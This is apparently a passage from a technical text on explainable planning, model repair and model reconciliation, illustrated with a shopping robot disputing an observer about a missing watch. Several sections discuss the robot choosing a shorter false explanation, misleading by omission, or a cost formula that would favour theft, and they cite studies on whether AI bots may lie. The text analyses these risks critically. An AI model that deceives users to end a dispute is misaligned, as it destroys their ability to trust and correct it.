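4. List every change that could help: drop the precondition, have an earlier action make the fact true, or stop an earlier action from making it false.
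5. Choose the smallest set of changes that includes at least one from every list so far, and return to step 1.

This is the hitting-set technique that some reconciliation programs also use. The smallest repair may be to an action other than the one that failed. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a four-step plan fails at two actions. Removing their unmet preconditions takes three changes, but changing the effects of an earlier action takes two.

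To test the method, Lin and colleagues damaged 38 planning models, adding one error to 10%, 30% or 50% of the actions. This gave 5,460 problems, each with one plan that should have worked. The program solved all but one within half a second, which is fast enough for a conversation. However, only 72.63% of its repairs corrected an error the researchers had introduced, or 76.43% with several plans per model. Lin and colleagues do not treat these numbers as a measure of quality, because someone with a real flawed model would not know what the errors were and would have to judge each suggestion. A robot in a dispute has the same problem, and a repair that makes the observer's plan work may still be false.

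### The voucher

The voucher example shows that a small repair can be badly wrong. Suppose the robot's model has an action "buy x with y", where x is an object and y is a means of payment. The action's preconditions are that the robot is holding x and that y is available. Its effects are that the robot has bought x and that y is no longer available. At the start, only the coin is available.

The observer's plan is to pick up both objects, buy the glasses with the coin, buy the watch with the voucher, and leave. It fails at the second purchase, where no voucher is available. If the robot may change starting facts as well as actions, two repairs of a single step would admit the plan:

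| Repair | What the robot could then buy |
|---|---|
| There is a voucher in the basket | One more object |
| Buying needs no payment | Everything in the shop |

The second repair removes the precondition that y is available. The robot could then "buy" the watch with a coin it had already spent. Its model would list the watch as bought, so leaving with it would not break any norm. The model would still contain the ban on theft at full priority, but the ban would never apply.

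Both repairs are equally small, so counting changes cannot distinguish between them. The published method changes only actions, not starting facts, so in this model it would find only the second repair, which permits theft. Many disputes will be about starting facts, so a robot that uses model repair in disputes has to include them in the search.

The robot can use the observer's reason, as well as the plan, to choose which repair to test first. This observer said that there was a voucher and never claimed that the watch was free, so the robot should first check the basket for a voucher. If it finds one, it does not need the other repair. If the basket is empty, it should not adopt "buying needs no payment" instead, because the observer gave no grounds for that.

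Looking in the basket shows only what is there now. If someone has emptied it since the trip, the robot needs other evidence, such as its camera recordings or an account from the person who unpacked it.

### Plans that must fail

The robot can also rule out the dangerous repair by using a plan it knows does not work. Suppose on an earlier trip it tried to buy two objects with one coin and the payment failed. Any repair that would have let this plan succeed must be wrong, which rules out "buying needs no payment" but leaves "there is a voucher" as a possibility.

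Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier method in *Told You That Will Not Work*. Their program takes plans that should work and plans that should fail, along with the step where each failure occurs. It looks for the fewest changes that make every plan that should work succeed and every other plan fail at the right step. It can now add preconditions as well as remove them.

In the shop example, if the program could still change only actions, it could not find a repair after the refusal at the till, because nothing else in the model distinguishes paying with an absent voucher from paying with a spent coin. The published algorithm does not stop when no repair exists, so the robot would need a time limit. Reaching that limit without finding a repair would suggest, but not prove, that the error is in a starting fact.

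Lin and colleagues tested the program on 15 planning models with random errors, some making actions too easy and others too hard. They measured precision, the share of proposed changes that fixed a real error, and recall, the share of errors that the program fixed. Adding plans that must fail raised average recall from about 0.26 to 0.44, which still left more than half the errors unfixed. Average precision hardly changed, going from 0.70 to 0.67.

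They also built three models with errors typical of robotics. In one of them, a robot arm could pick up a block that had other blocks on top of it. The extended program repaired all three completely. The earlier program, given only plans that should work, found no repair for two of them. The errors in those two made actions too easy, so every plan that works in reality also worked in the flawed models.

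For norms, a list of failing plans will always be incomplete. A robot may know that one coin does not buy two objects without having tried to buy three with it. *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* (Sheng and Bercher, 2026) proposes stating the requirements on a repaired model in temporal logic, the kind of language already used for the shopping robot's norms. A single rule can then cover infinitely many plans. For the shop, the rule could be that every purchase in a plan requires an unspent means of payment.

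### Choosing a repair with a language model

Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati surveyed this field in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (2025). According to Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, the survey distinguishes repairing a flawed model from learning one from scratch, and sorts repair methods by what the new model must do, such as make a problem solvable or allow or exclude particular plans. The survey also discusses which of the possible repaired models to aim for.

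Which of these requirements applies depends on the observer's complaint. If the observer names a plan, the repaired model must allow that plan. If the observer insists only that some honest plan must have existed, the repaired model only has to make the problem solvable, which far more repairs can do. The robot should therefore try to get a specific plan from the observer before it starts repairing its model.

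People choose among repairs partly by what words mean. They know that "buy" involves payment, for example, but the programs of Lin and colleagues ignore the names of actions and facts. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tested whether language models could use these names. It used 12 of the 15 flawed planning models from 2025 and compared the results with those of the hitting-set program. The main score was F₁, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

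| Method | Mean F₁ | Share of test plans that behave correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting sets | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.2, without the test plans | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the test plans | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The language models were much better at finding the real errors, and they had improved quickly. At default settings and without the test plans, the best model from 2025 scored 0.53 and the best from 2026 scored 0.85. But their repairs did not always make the given plans behave as required. On the planning model Thoughtful, both language models in the table satisfied only 6% of the tests, while the hitting-set program satisfies every test by construction.

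Bavandpour and Bercher warn that the planning models are public and so may have been in the language models' training data. They recommend having a language model rank the plausible repairs and a conventional program check them against the tests, but they have not built this combination yet. In the shop, the language model would probably rank a forgotten voucher far above free watches. The program would check that the observer's plan now works and that using a coin twice still fails, but neither the model nor the program could establish that the voucher exists.

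### Keeping several repairs until a test decides

Until the robot has looked in the basket, it can keep every repair to its model that fits the evidence. It can give a probability to each repair and to the possibility that its original model was right.

Hwang and Won measured the benefit on 24 simulated devices. Each device had two stages, and each stage accepted some combinations of four on-off settings and rejected others. A controller started with a wrong rule for every stage and received six observations. A language model, GPT-6-Astra, then proposed a corrected rule that fitted the observations. It recovered the true rule in 16 of 48 cases. In the other 32, the proposed rule fitted the observations but was still wrong.

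For each task, the controller could try a route through the device or use a backup that always worked, at a cost of 8 units. One version relied entirely on the language model's repair. Another gave that repair half the probability and divided the rest equally among all the repairs that fitted the evidence. Including the alternatives lowered the total cost over 1,536 tasks by 2.14%, from 9,227.25 to 9,029.75. Costs fell on eight devices, rose on nine and stayed the same on seven.

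The controller could also pay for a test before choosing. Hwang and Won value a test a by

G(a) = V − E[V after a] − c(a)

where V is the expected cost of the best choice available now, E[V after a] is the average expected cost of the best choice once the result is known, and c(a) is the price of the test. A test is worth paying for only if G(a) is positive, which requires that some result would change the choice.

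Suppose the robot is home, thinks there is a 30% chance that a voucher is in the basket, and can look at a cost of 0.25. Returning to the shop costs 3. If the robot cannot buy the watch, the user has to fetch it later, at a cost of 8. Returning without looking has an expected cost of 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6, so the robot would do better to leave the errand to the user, at a cost of 8. If it looks first, it returns only when there is a voucher, and the expected cost, excluding the look, is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5. The net value of looking is 8 − 6.5 − 0.25 = 1.25.

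This calculation leaves out the dispute. If the shop had closed for good, looking in the basket would not change any route, and G(a) would be negative. The robot would still need to look, because the result determines whether it should correct the observer or admit a mistake. To use Hwang and Won's rule in a dispute, the robot would also have to penalize false answers to the observer.

In the experiment, tests priced at 0.25 each reduced the total by a further 7.83%, tests priced at 1 hardly reduced it, and at 4 the controller bought none. When the price included resetting and preparing the device, tests were no longer worthwhile for single tasks. They could be worthwhile for a device with 64 jobs, where they lowered the total by 5.07% and recovered their cost after 20 jobs. A household robot that shops every week is closer to the 64-job case, since an error about vouchers would recur.

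The controller also learned from ordinary work. Over the 64 jobs, a controller that gave every compatible repair equal probability and ran no tests had a total of 7,959.5, where lower is better. One that favored the language model's repair and ran tests had a total of 8,069.25, a difference small enough to be chance. Without tests, favoring the language model's repair was clearly worse, at 8,500.25. That controller used the backup on 741 jobs, compared with 571 for equal probabilities, so it saw fewer results that could have exposed its errors. The robot that never offers a voucher at the till likewise misses results that could show its model is wrong.

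Instead of testing, a robot can look for a plan that works under most of its candidate models. Such plans may be long, though, and a simple test like looking in a basket is usually easier. In one transport problem in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, five uncertain details gave 32 possible models. A plan with 48 actions met a robustness requirement of 0.3, and meeting a requirement of 0.4 needed 66 actions.

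### When both are partly wrong

The check may show that both parties had the facts wrong. For example, the robot might find the voucher and read that it is valid only for glasses.

| | Robot believed | Observer believed | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a voucher? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What does it pay for? | No belief | Any object | Glasses only |

The observer's plan, to pay for the watch with the voucher, would have failed at the till. A robot that tested only this plan would wrongly conclude that the violation was unavoidable. The robot could have avoided it by buying the glasses with the voucher and the watch with the coin, a plan that neither of them had thought of.

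After any repair, the robot should therefore plan again from the corrected facts and check whether the best outcome is still worse than (0,0). If the voucher had expired the day before, the new search would find no violation-free plan. The robot would have been wrong about the basket but right that it had to leave the watch behind. Its explanation would have to mention both the voucher and the expiry date.

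Two-way reconciliation extends the usual method by allowing corrections to either the robot's model or the person's. The robot lists the differences between the two models and checks those that affect whether a violation-free plan exists. It then changes whichever model the evidence contradicts, or both. The assistive robot of Besch and colleagues does part of this by letting a user overwrite a wrong entry.

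The parties cannot check some differences by looking, so they have to argue. *RADAR-X* (Karthik, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) describes a decision support system in which the user proposes alternatives to a suggested plan. The system explains how the alternatives compare with the plan, uses the exchange to learn the user's unstated preferences, and offers revised plans to reach a consensus. Seeking consensus suits a choice about what to do next, but in a dispute about what happened, the parties could agree on something false.

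Formal argumentation gives a way to decide which claims stand. In the framework that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, arguments attack one another, and a cautious reasoner accepts an argument only if accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it. The dispute in the shop might run as follows:

- **A, from the robot:** I could not pay for both objects, because I had only one coin.
- **B, from the observer:** There was a voucher in the basket. This attacks A.
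- **C, from the robot:** My camera showed an empty basket. This attacks B.
- **D, from the observer:** A leaflet was covering the voucher. This attacks C.

Nothing attacks D, so D stands and defeats C. That leaves B standing, and B defeats A. The robot has to give up its claim that it could not pay for both, although it was right about the coin and honest about the camera. If it then lifts the leaflet and finds nothing, it has a new argument against B, and A stands again.

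Either the robot or the person can lose such an exchange, which is an advantage over methods that correct only the observer. But the framework accepts any claim that goes unanswered, so a persistent person could keep inventing evidence, such as leaflets. The robot should give more weight to what it or a third party can observe than to who spoke last.

### Admitting that the violation was avoidable

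Once the robot has found a valid voucher, it should explicitly withdraw its earlier explanation, because the observer may have believed it. It could say, "I was wrong. There was a voucher in the basket, and I could have used it to buy the watch." This correction covers both the robot's false belief and the plan it missed as a result, as a good correction of the observer would have.

The robot should first say that the violation was avoidable, and only then explain why it missed the alternative. It can also say that its plan was the best one given what it knew, which is true and shows the observer that the robot did not rank the errand too low. But an observer who hears this first may think the robot is repeating the claim that nothing better was possible.

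The reason the robot gives depends on the kind of error. "I did not look in the basket" explains why it had a fact wrong, "I thought the till took only coins" explains why it had an action wrong, and "I stopped planning too soon" explains why it missed a plan. Each suggests a different remedy, and the observer can judge whether the robot has adopted the right one. A robot that has only noted the voucher should not promise to do better next time, but if it will now check the basket before every trip, it can say so.

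If the basket has been emptied and no record survives, the robot cannot honestly say whether the violation was avoidable. It can say that it had one coin, that it did not check for a voucher, and that a voucher would have let it buy the watch. Whether an apology or a denial does more to restore trust is an empirical question, but a robot that knows it was wrong cannot honestly deny it.

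## Deciding how much to say without misleading

After checking its own facts and computing the corrections, the robot still has to choose what to say. In the shop example with four differences, the observer believes there is a second coin and does not know about the cash machine, the card it requires or the fresh paint. The robot could truthfully mention one, two or all four of these, in different orders, during the errand or after it. It could also say something false that would satisfy the observer just as well.

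### How many corrections to give

If the robot gives only the minimally complete explanation, the single coin, it risks a second dispute, over the cash machine. The monotonic explanation avoids that dispute by adding one statement, about the card. The full list also includes the paint, which is irrelevant to the watch, and real lists can be much longer than four items.

The robot should mention the card if the observer is likely enough to find the machine. Suppose one more statement takes c of the listener's time and attention, a second dispute would take d, and the observer will find the machine with probability p. The robot should mention the card when p·d > c. If a dispute takes ten times as much time and attention as a statement, any chance above 10% is enough. An observer standing in the shop easily meets that threshold, but someone who never goes there may not.

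This calculation covers only the present complaint. A user who never hears about the card won't think to give the robot one, so the robot may come home without something again next week. Zhang and Zakershahrak add that the most concise explanation is not always the best, because some redundancy can help people understand.

### How much people change their minds

To predict what the observer will believe after an explanation, reconciliation programs make exactly the stated corrections to the observer's model. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, doubt that people revise their beliefs so sparingly. Formal theories of belief revision usually recommend the smallest change that removes a contradiction, which keeps beliefs that nobody has given a reason to drop. The argument against minimal change is that people who meet a contradiction first look for its cause. Once they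 find one, they may change more beliefs than consistency requires, because knowing the cause is a better guide to what to do next.

In their example, Alice believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. Bob tells her that Charlie sleeps well, thanks to a coping strategy. Let K be the simple facts that follow from Alice's beliefs before this, and K′ the facts that follow afterward. Vasileiou and Yeoh measure the change as

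|K △ K′| / |K ∪ K′|

which is the share of all these facts that appear in only one of the two sets. If Alice makes an exception for Charlie alone, the change is 3/6. If she gives up the rule, she also loses her reason to think Diana has insomnia, and the change is 4/6.

*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with problems of this kind. In the first, 62 people explained contradictions for themselves. Of the 499 classifiable explanations, 83% changed the general rule and the rest denied a particular fact. In the second, 60 people received an explanation from a source described as trustworthy, and 86% of their revisions changed more than necessary. (The 2024 paper gives 92% for this experiment, with two of the three types of problem.) The third experiment replaced the general rules with statements about specific cases, and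 67% of revisions changed more than necessary. People made an average of 2.14 changes in the simplest problems, where one was enough, and 3.81 in the hardest, where two were enough.

The first two results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers classified even a single rule change as non-minimal, although they note that a standard formal theory treats dropping the rule and dropping the fact as equally valid. The explanations in the second experiment also described exceptions to the rule, which directed people toward changing it. The third experiment is more convincing because the researchers counted the changes. In all three, people revised beliefs about everyday matters that they had just read, not their own beliefs about what a robot could have done.

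If the finding carries over to robots, people will draw conclusions that the robot did not state. Suppose the user remembers putting two coins in the robot's purse and assumes that money put in the purse reaches the shop. When the user hears that there was only one coin, they could give up either the memory or the assumption. If they give up the assumption, they will conclude that the robot loses money. If the second "coin" was a button, the robot can prevent that conclusion by saying so. That explanation is longer than the minimal one, but it changes fewer of the user's beliefs.

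Vasileiou and Yeoh conclude that model reconciliation may need to allow for larger revisions. The robot should therefore ask what the observer now thinks happened, because its own prediction may be wrong. The experiments did not compare short explanations with long ones, so they don't show that the robot should list every difference.

### The order of the corrections

Zhang and Zakershahrak use an example of two friends to show why order matters. Amy suggests a trip to an outlet store. Monica replies that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and only then that the shops are closed for a holiday. If Monica had mentioned the holiday first, Amy could have switched to the park at once, and the car and the weather would have been good news for the new plan.

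They propose choosing the order that minimizes

Σ ρᵢ

where ρᵢ is the difference between the plans the listener expects before and after correction i. The difference can be in the plans' costs or in the number of edits that turn one plan into the other. Squaring each ρᵢ favors several small changes over one large one.

The shop shows what this measure captures. These are the edits to the observer's expected plan, counting each action added or removed:

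| Order of corrections | Edits at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One coin, cash machine, card | 2, 3, 3 | 8 |
| Cash machine, card, one coin | 0, 0, 2 | 2 |
| One coin, card, cash machine | 2, 0, 0 | 2 |

In the first order, the observer rules out the watch, reconsiders it when the machine is mentioned, and then rules it out again. The other two orders tie, although one of them answers a question about a watch by talking about a cash machine. Starting with the coin is better, because the observer can stop listening once the answer is clear.

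Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, learned from people what order to explain things in, instead of fixing a measure in advance. Participants played a rescuer who tells a trapped person about changes in a damaged building, one at a time. A program then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a scoring rule from people's choices. Each step's score was a weighted sum of features, such as how much the expected plan changed. After training on 66 responses, the program predicted 23 of 27 responses to new scenarios.

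They tested the effect on listeners in a second task, in which people had to escape from a damaged nuclear plant after hearing which passages were dangerous. With the learned order, 26 of 27 people found the correct plan, compared with 41 of 48 who heard the warnings in random order and 8 of 12 who heard them by distance from the start. People also reported the lowest workload with the learned order, scoring 41.9 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 52.5 and 58.4 for the other two. With groups this small, the difference in correct plans between the learned and random orders could easily be chance. The researchers also used only 87 of 163 responses, discarding those from people who failed a check question or took more than four minutes, so the results may leave out the people who found the explanations hardest.

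### Explaining during the task

An earlier paper from the same group, *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019), describes a program that spreads the corrections over the robot's task. The program finds the first action where the robot's plan differs from the one the person expects, and gives the necessary corrections just before that action. It then updates its estimate of the person's model and looks for the next difference.

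The researchers built three versions. The first keeps later corrections from making earlier actions look wrong again. The second considers only the next action, assuming that a busy person does not look back. The third allows for several equally good plans and accepts the robot's actions so far if they match the beginning of any of them.

People watched a simulated Mars rover carry out 30 actions and judged whether each was questionable, while also solving spatial puzzles. Two of the actions were random insertions, so a perfect observer would have questioned only those two. The study recruited 150 people and kept the 94 who caught both.

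| When the corrections came | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| All before the task | 0.804 | 7.3 |
| Split at random over the task | 0.746 | 8.8 |
| Before the actions they explain (three versions) | 0.852 to 0.872 | 4.9 to 5.3 |

Splitting the information randomly did worse than giving it all at the start, so the benefit came from the timing and not just from shorter messages. But the amount of information also varied, since the version with the highest accuracy gave three corrections and the explanation before the task gave five. People who received corrections at the relevant moments also reported a lower overall workload.

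The shopping robot could apply this by sending a message from the shelf: "I have one coin, so I can buy only one of these." The user might reply that there is a voucher in the basket. If the robot explains before the purchase, the user can correct it in time to change what it buys, whereas an explanation at home can only establish who was right. This advantage doesn't depend on the workload results replicating, but the user must be reachable during the errand.

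### Choosing a plan that needs less explaining

A robot can sometimes avoid explaining by choosing an explicable plan, one that already matches what the observer expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, combine the two approaches. Their program looks for a plan π and a set of corrections E that minimize

|E| + α·(C(π, M^R) − C*(M^R))

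The first term is the number of corrections, and the second is the plan's extra cost compared with the robot's best plan. The robot must be able to carry out π, and π must be optimal in the observer's corrected model. When α is large, extra cost counts heavily, so the robot follows its best plan and explains more. The robot accepts a higher-cost plan when α is small so that it can explain less.

In their example, a robot in a collapsed building must photograph a location, and the route its commander expects is blocked. To explain its best route, the robot must correct the commander about the blocked path and two newly opened ones. If it takes a worse route that requires clearing rubble, it only has to mention the blocked path. Across the maps in their experiment, optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, balanced plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one, and fully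 explicable plans had a cost of 16 and needed none. These averages come from different numbers of maps, so they give only a rough idea of how much plan cost rises when the robot makes fewer corrections.

Even when α is zero, the program may have to explain something, because the robot may be unable to carry out the plan the observer expects. This always happens when every available plan breaks a norm but the observer believes there is one that doesn't. In the shop, whatever the robot does will look worse than the expected plan until the robot corrects the observer's belief about the second coin.

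The formula is also dangerous if it treats a norm violation as another cost. A user who stays at home sees only what the robot brings back, so if the robot stole the watch, this user would see exactly what they expected. Suppose a theft adds 10 to the plan's cost and α is 0.05. Stealing the watch without explaining anything scores 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, while buying the glasses and giving one correction scores 1. The program would choose the theft. To prevent this, the robot should first find the plans with the lowest violation cost and apply the formula only to those. For instance, if the user wrongly thinks the short way home is closed, the robot can take it and explain, or take the long way and say nothing, since neither choice affects a norm.

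In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues extend the idea by adding a penalty for whatever still looks odd after the explanation. They also let ordinary actions convey corrections. For example, the shopping robot could hold its purse open in front of the phone camera before paying, showing the user the single coin without a separate explanation.

The search is slow. With ten differences between the models, a simplified version of the 2019 program took 53 to 5,576 seconds on six test problems. But it does this while planning, so the person does not have to wait for it after asking a question.

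### When the false explanation is shorter

Suppose the robot says, "The shop sells one item per customer." This is false, but it would satisfy the observer. This single statement passes the completeness test because it rules out every plan for buying both objects. It works better than the true statement about the coin, because the observer will not object again after finding the cash machine. The shortest set of true corrections that also prevents this second objection has two statements.

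A program that looked only for short, lasting explanations would therefore choose the lie. The published searches exclude it by requiring that every added statement come from the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a planner without this requirement could give explanations that were false according to its own model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes a related risk, that systems that learn from users' reactions may end up giving whatever explanations users find satisfying, whether or not they are true.

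Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked people what they thought of such lies. In one scenario, rubble has blocked several places in a building, and a rescuer's roundabout route makes sense only to a teammate who knows about all of them. A much shorter but false explanation, that one particular door is blocked, would also justify the route.

The 147 participants rated this and other kinds of misleading behavior on a five-point scale. In one group, the participant misled a human teammate. In another, a robot misled a human, and in the third, the participant misled a robot. Many people were clearly for or clearly against the behavior. Attitudes were nearly the same whether a person or a robot misled the human, and more favorable when the victim was a robot. People leaned toward accepting the lie about the door, but this support disappeared when they learned that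 the teammate would probably find out, except when the teammate was a robot.

These answers do not justify letting a household robot lie. Participants rated a statement that began "It is fine to provide this untrue information" and included the claim that the lie served its purpose, which may have encouraged agreement. They judged the lie as outside observers or as the one telling it, and none had been deceived. The lies also helped a team work faster. Chakraborti and Kambhampati explicitly leave aside lies that hide mistakes, which a robot that has broken a norm may have reason to tell.

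The survey also let participants simplify honestly by saying that two parts of the building had no connection on the upper side. This was true, although the planner had not reasoned in those terms. The option had strong support, and only 15% of those with a human teammate opposed it. In the shop, the robot could similarly say, "I had no way to pay for both." This covers the coin and the card, and it remains true after the observer finds the machine. The sentence is not listed in the robot's model but follows from the statements that are, so a robot that uses such summaries needs a slightly looser rule that allows whatever its model implies.

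*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018), a longer version of the paper, compares these lies with those doctors tell patients. It cites the philosopher Sissela Bok, who argues that the harm accumulates because placebos work only while patients trust their doctors, and that trust is likely to erode as the practice becomes known. A household robot has the same problem because it has to explain itself to the same user repeatedly. Once the user has caught it inventing a shop rule, they will no longer accept "I had only one coin" as an explanation, even when it is true.

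### Omissions and "nothing else was possible"

A robot can mislead without saying anything false. Sreedharan and colleagues raise the possibility that a minimal explanation is a lie by omission, since the robot deliberately leaves some of the observer's errors uncorrected. In the shop, leaving out the paint is harmless. It is riskier to leave out the card, but the observer still correctly concludes that the robot could not have brought home both objects honestly.

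It would be different if the robot had set out with two coins and dropped one on the way. "I had only one coin" would still be true and would still pass every test in a model that starts when the robot reaches the shop. But the observer would wrongly conclude that the robot was not at fault. An omission misleads when the missing fact would change the observer's answer to the question they asked. A user who asks why there is no watch is asking about the whole errand, so the robot should search for a violation-free plan that starts when it left home.

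The robot may also be tempted to make the broadest claim available, because it sounds the most final. Several similar sentences differ in what they commit the robot to:

| What the robot says | When it is true |
|---|---|
| "Nothing else was possible." | Never in this shop, since the robot could have bought the watch instead, left with nothing, or stolen |
| "I could not have kept every rule." | If the robot's facts are right and no violation-free plan existed from the start of the errand |
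| "Once I reached the shop, I could not have kept every rule." | Even if the robot lost a coin on the way |
| "I found no way to keep every rule." | Even if the search was incomplete or the facts were wrong |

The last sentence is the safest, but it can still mislead. If the robot has a complete proof, the sentence makes the evidence sound weaker than it is. If the robot searched for only a second, it should say so.

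### What an outsider could check

If corrections must agree with the robot's model, the robot will be honest but may still be wrong. *Truthful AI* (2021) draws this distinction for AI systems that use language. An honest system avoids asserting what it does not believe, and a truthful one mostly avoids asserting falsehoods. The paper also defines a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. An example is a robot saying "There is no voucher in the basket" without looking.

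To check for honesty, an outsider such as a repair technician would need a copy of the robot's model from before the complaint. Otherwise the robot could add a one-per-customer rule afterward and appear consistent. With that copy, the outsider could do the following:

1. Look for each statement in the saved model, or check that it follows from the model. "One item per customer" fails here.
2. Compare the statements with the receipt, the price tags and the cashier's account. The claim about the voucher could pass the first check and fail this one.
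3. Run a different planner on the saved model, starting from the beginning of the errand, to see whether a violation-free plan exists.
4. Give the observer's model the true facts that the robot left out, in different combinations, and see whether a violation-free plan reappears. If one does, the explanation depended on the observer's ignorance.

Most users have no access to the model, but they can question the robot. *Truthful AI* uses the term "truthfulness amplification" for asking a truthful system whether an earlier statement was misleading. The user could ask how many coins the robot had when it left home, or whether it knows anything that would make its explanation less convincing. The question about the coins is more useful because a robot that lied the first time may lie again, and the user can check its answer against what they put in the purse.

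## Whether people understand and accept corrections to their model

A program can check that a correction leaves no plan better than the robot's in its estimate of the observer's model, but it can't check whether the observer will understand and accept the correction. To understand it, the observer has to work out what it implies about the robot's plan. Accepting it means giving up a belief because the robot has contradicted it. Researchers have tested understanding much more than acceptance.

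### Explaining a plan to a teammate

Chakraborti and colleagues ran two user studies of model reconciliation in 2018, and *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* cites these studies in 2026 as evidence that people understand such explanations. Both studies simulate a search-and-rescue mission like the one described earlier, in which the robot's commander has an outdated map of the building.

In one study, participants explained plans to a teammate whose map was faulty. They saw each plan drawn on the true map, next to the teammate's map, and marked changes on the teammate's map to convince the teammate that the plan would work and that no better one existed. Twelve people explained 12 plans each with only these instructions, and another ten were also told to use as little information as possible. The researchers recruited participants through an email to students.

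The researchers then compared each set of markings with the explanations their algorithms would produce. People with no limit on length mostly listed every difference, as in a model patch explanation, while those who had to be brief mostly gave a minimally complete explanation. Plan patches were rare in both groups.

Chakraborti and colleagues predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details without being told to, but this prediction failed. They suggest this was because the full lists were short and nobody was in a hurry. The result shows that people can usually find the smallest correction by eye on small maps, but not that they naturally prefer it. If the shopping robot behaved like the unrestricted group, it would mention the fresh paint.

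The published version, which Chakraborti and colleagues presented in 2019, adds that the researchers had primed participants to mark changes on the map. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude in their book that people often produce this kind of explanation naturally, but this priming makes the study weak evidence for that.

Most participants agreed that the map changes were necessary to explain their plans. They were less sure that the changes were sufficient, and many added comments. Some contrasted the plan with a particular alternative, and some compared costs. The shop equivalent would be "I had one coin, and the two objects cost two" instead of only "I had one coin". The longer sentence also helps an observer who knows the facts but hasn't done the arithmetic.

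### What an observer learns by watching

Some of the explanations did not match any type that the algorithms produce. In some of these, Chakraborti and colleagues noticed that people left out what a teammate could infer from seeing the plan succeed. If the robot drives through a corridor that the commander's map shows as blocked, the commander can conclude that the corridor is clear. An explanation given after the event could therefore be shorter than one given beforehand.

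This helps little when the complaint is about a norm violation. The observer has to learn both that the robot's plan could be carried out and that no plan could have avoided a violation, but watching the robot shows them only the first. Someone who sees it buy the glasses learns that it had at least one coin, but not whether it had a second. If it then leaves without the watch, they can't tell whether it lacked the money or was careless.

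When the observer sees the robot's plan π succeed with one item missing and no thefts, they learn that its violation cost is V(π, M) = (0,1), where M is the true model of the shop. The best achievable outcome, V*(M), is therefore no worse than (0,1). But the dispute is about whether V*(M) is (0,0), which watching π doesn't settle. To rule out even one foil by observation, the observer would have to see the robot try it and fail, for example by taking the watch to the till with an empty purse. The robot therefore can't leave the missing coin out of its explanation.

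### Judging the robot's plan

In the other study by Chakraborti and colleagues, 27 people aged 19 to 31 played the commander in a game. They knew their map might differ from the robot's. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and judged whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. They could first ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or they could pass.

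| Choice | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct judgment | +50 |
| Wrong judgment | −20 |
| Asking for an explanation | −5 |
| Passing | 0 |
| Approving a plan that could not be carried out | −400 |

Participants received $10 and a bonus that rose in steps from $3 at 240 points to $10 at 540. The researchers announced the 400-point penalty to discourage people from approving plans they didn't understand, but every plan in the game could be carried out.

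On six of the maps, the robot followed its own best plan, and anyone who asked received one of three types of explanation at random: minimally complete, plan patch or model patch. On the other six, the robot sometimes followed an explicable plan or a balanced plan, which is a compromise between its best plan and an explicable one.

Chakraborti and colleagues report that people who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly" able to make the correct choice. They chart the shares for the three types of explanation but give no percentages in the text and no significance test.

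The correct answer depended on the explanation. After a minimally complete or model patch explanation, it was that the plan was the best available. On some maps (the paper says four in one place and five in another), the plan patch explanation did not rule out every better route, so the correct answer was only that the plan worked. People usually answered correctly there too, which suggests that they were checking the plan against the corrected map rather than just approving whatever the robot had explained.

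This is the most useful result for the shopping robot. If its explanation is incomplete, an observer will probably notice that a better plan still seems possible and keep complaining.

The study can't show how much the corrections helped, because no group judged the same plans without them. When the explanation was complete, the correct answer was always to approve the plan, so a participant who approved every plan would have had a perfect score on those maps. Only the incomplete explanations tested whether people could tell a complete explanation from an incomplete one.

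The researchers also left out the judgments of people who didn't ask for an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues defended this in 2021 by arguing that these people may have been working from a different model than the map on their screen. Model reconciliation assumes that the robot knows the person's model, so their judgments would not have been a fair test of it. But a robot in a home will also encounter such people, and the study provides little evidence of how well they would do.

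### Who asks for an explanation

The averages given earlier for plan cost and number of corrections come from this game, and they can be set beside how often people asked for an explanation:

| Plan | Average cost | Average number of corrections | Share of cases in which people asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 5.5 | 2.5 | About 60% |
| Balanced plan | 8.5 | 1 | Similar |
| Explicable plan | 16 | 0 | About a third |

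The explicable plan had almost three times the cost of the robot's best plan and only roughly halved the requests. Balanced plans didn't reduce them, because until the robot explains, a balanced plan also looks worse than the one the person expects. The percentages are approximate. The 2018 version bases them on 382 cases that needed an explanation and 65 others, although 27 people with 12 maps each would have produced only 324 cases.

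People asked for explanations of explicable plans partly because the game's scoring favored caution. They lost 5 points for requesting an explanation but would have lost 400 for approving a plan that failed. A participant who saw more than a 1.25% chance of failure therefore had reason to ask, if the explanation would settle whether the plan worked. Someone who asked on every map and judged every plan correctly would finish with 12 × 45 = 540 points, exactly enough for the top bonus. Chakraborti and colleagues also point out that people are not perfect planners, so they may need help even when the best route is on their own map.

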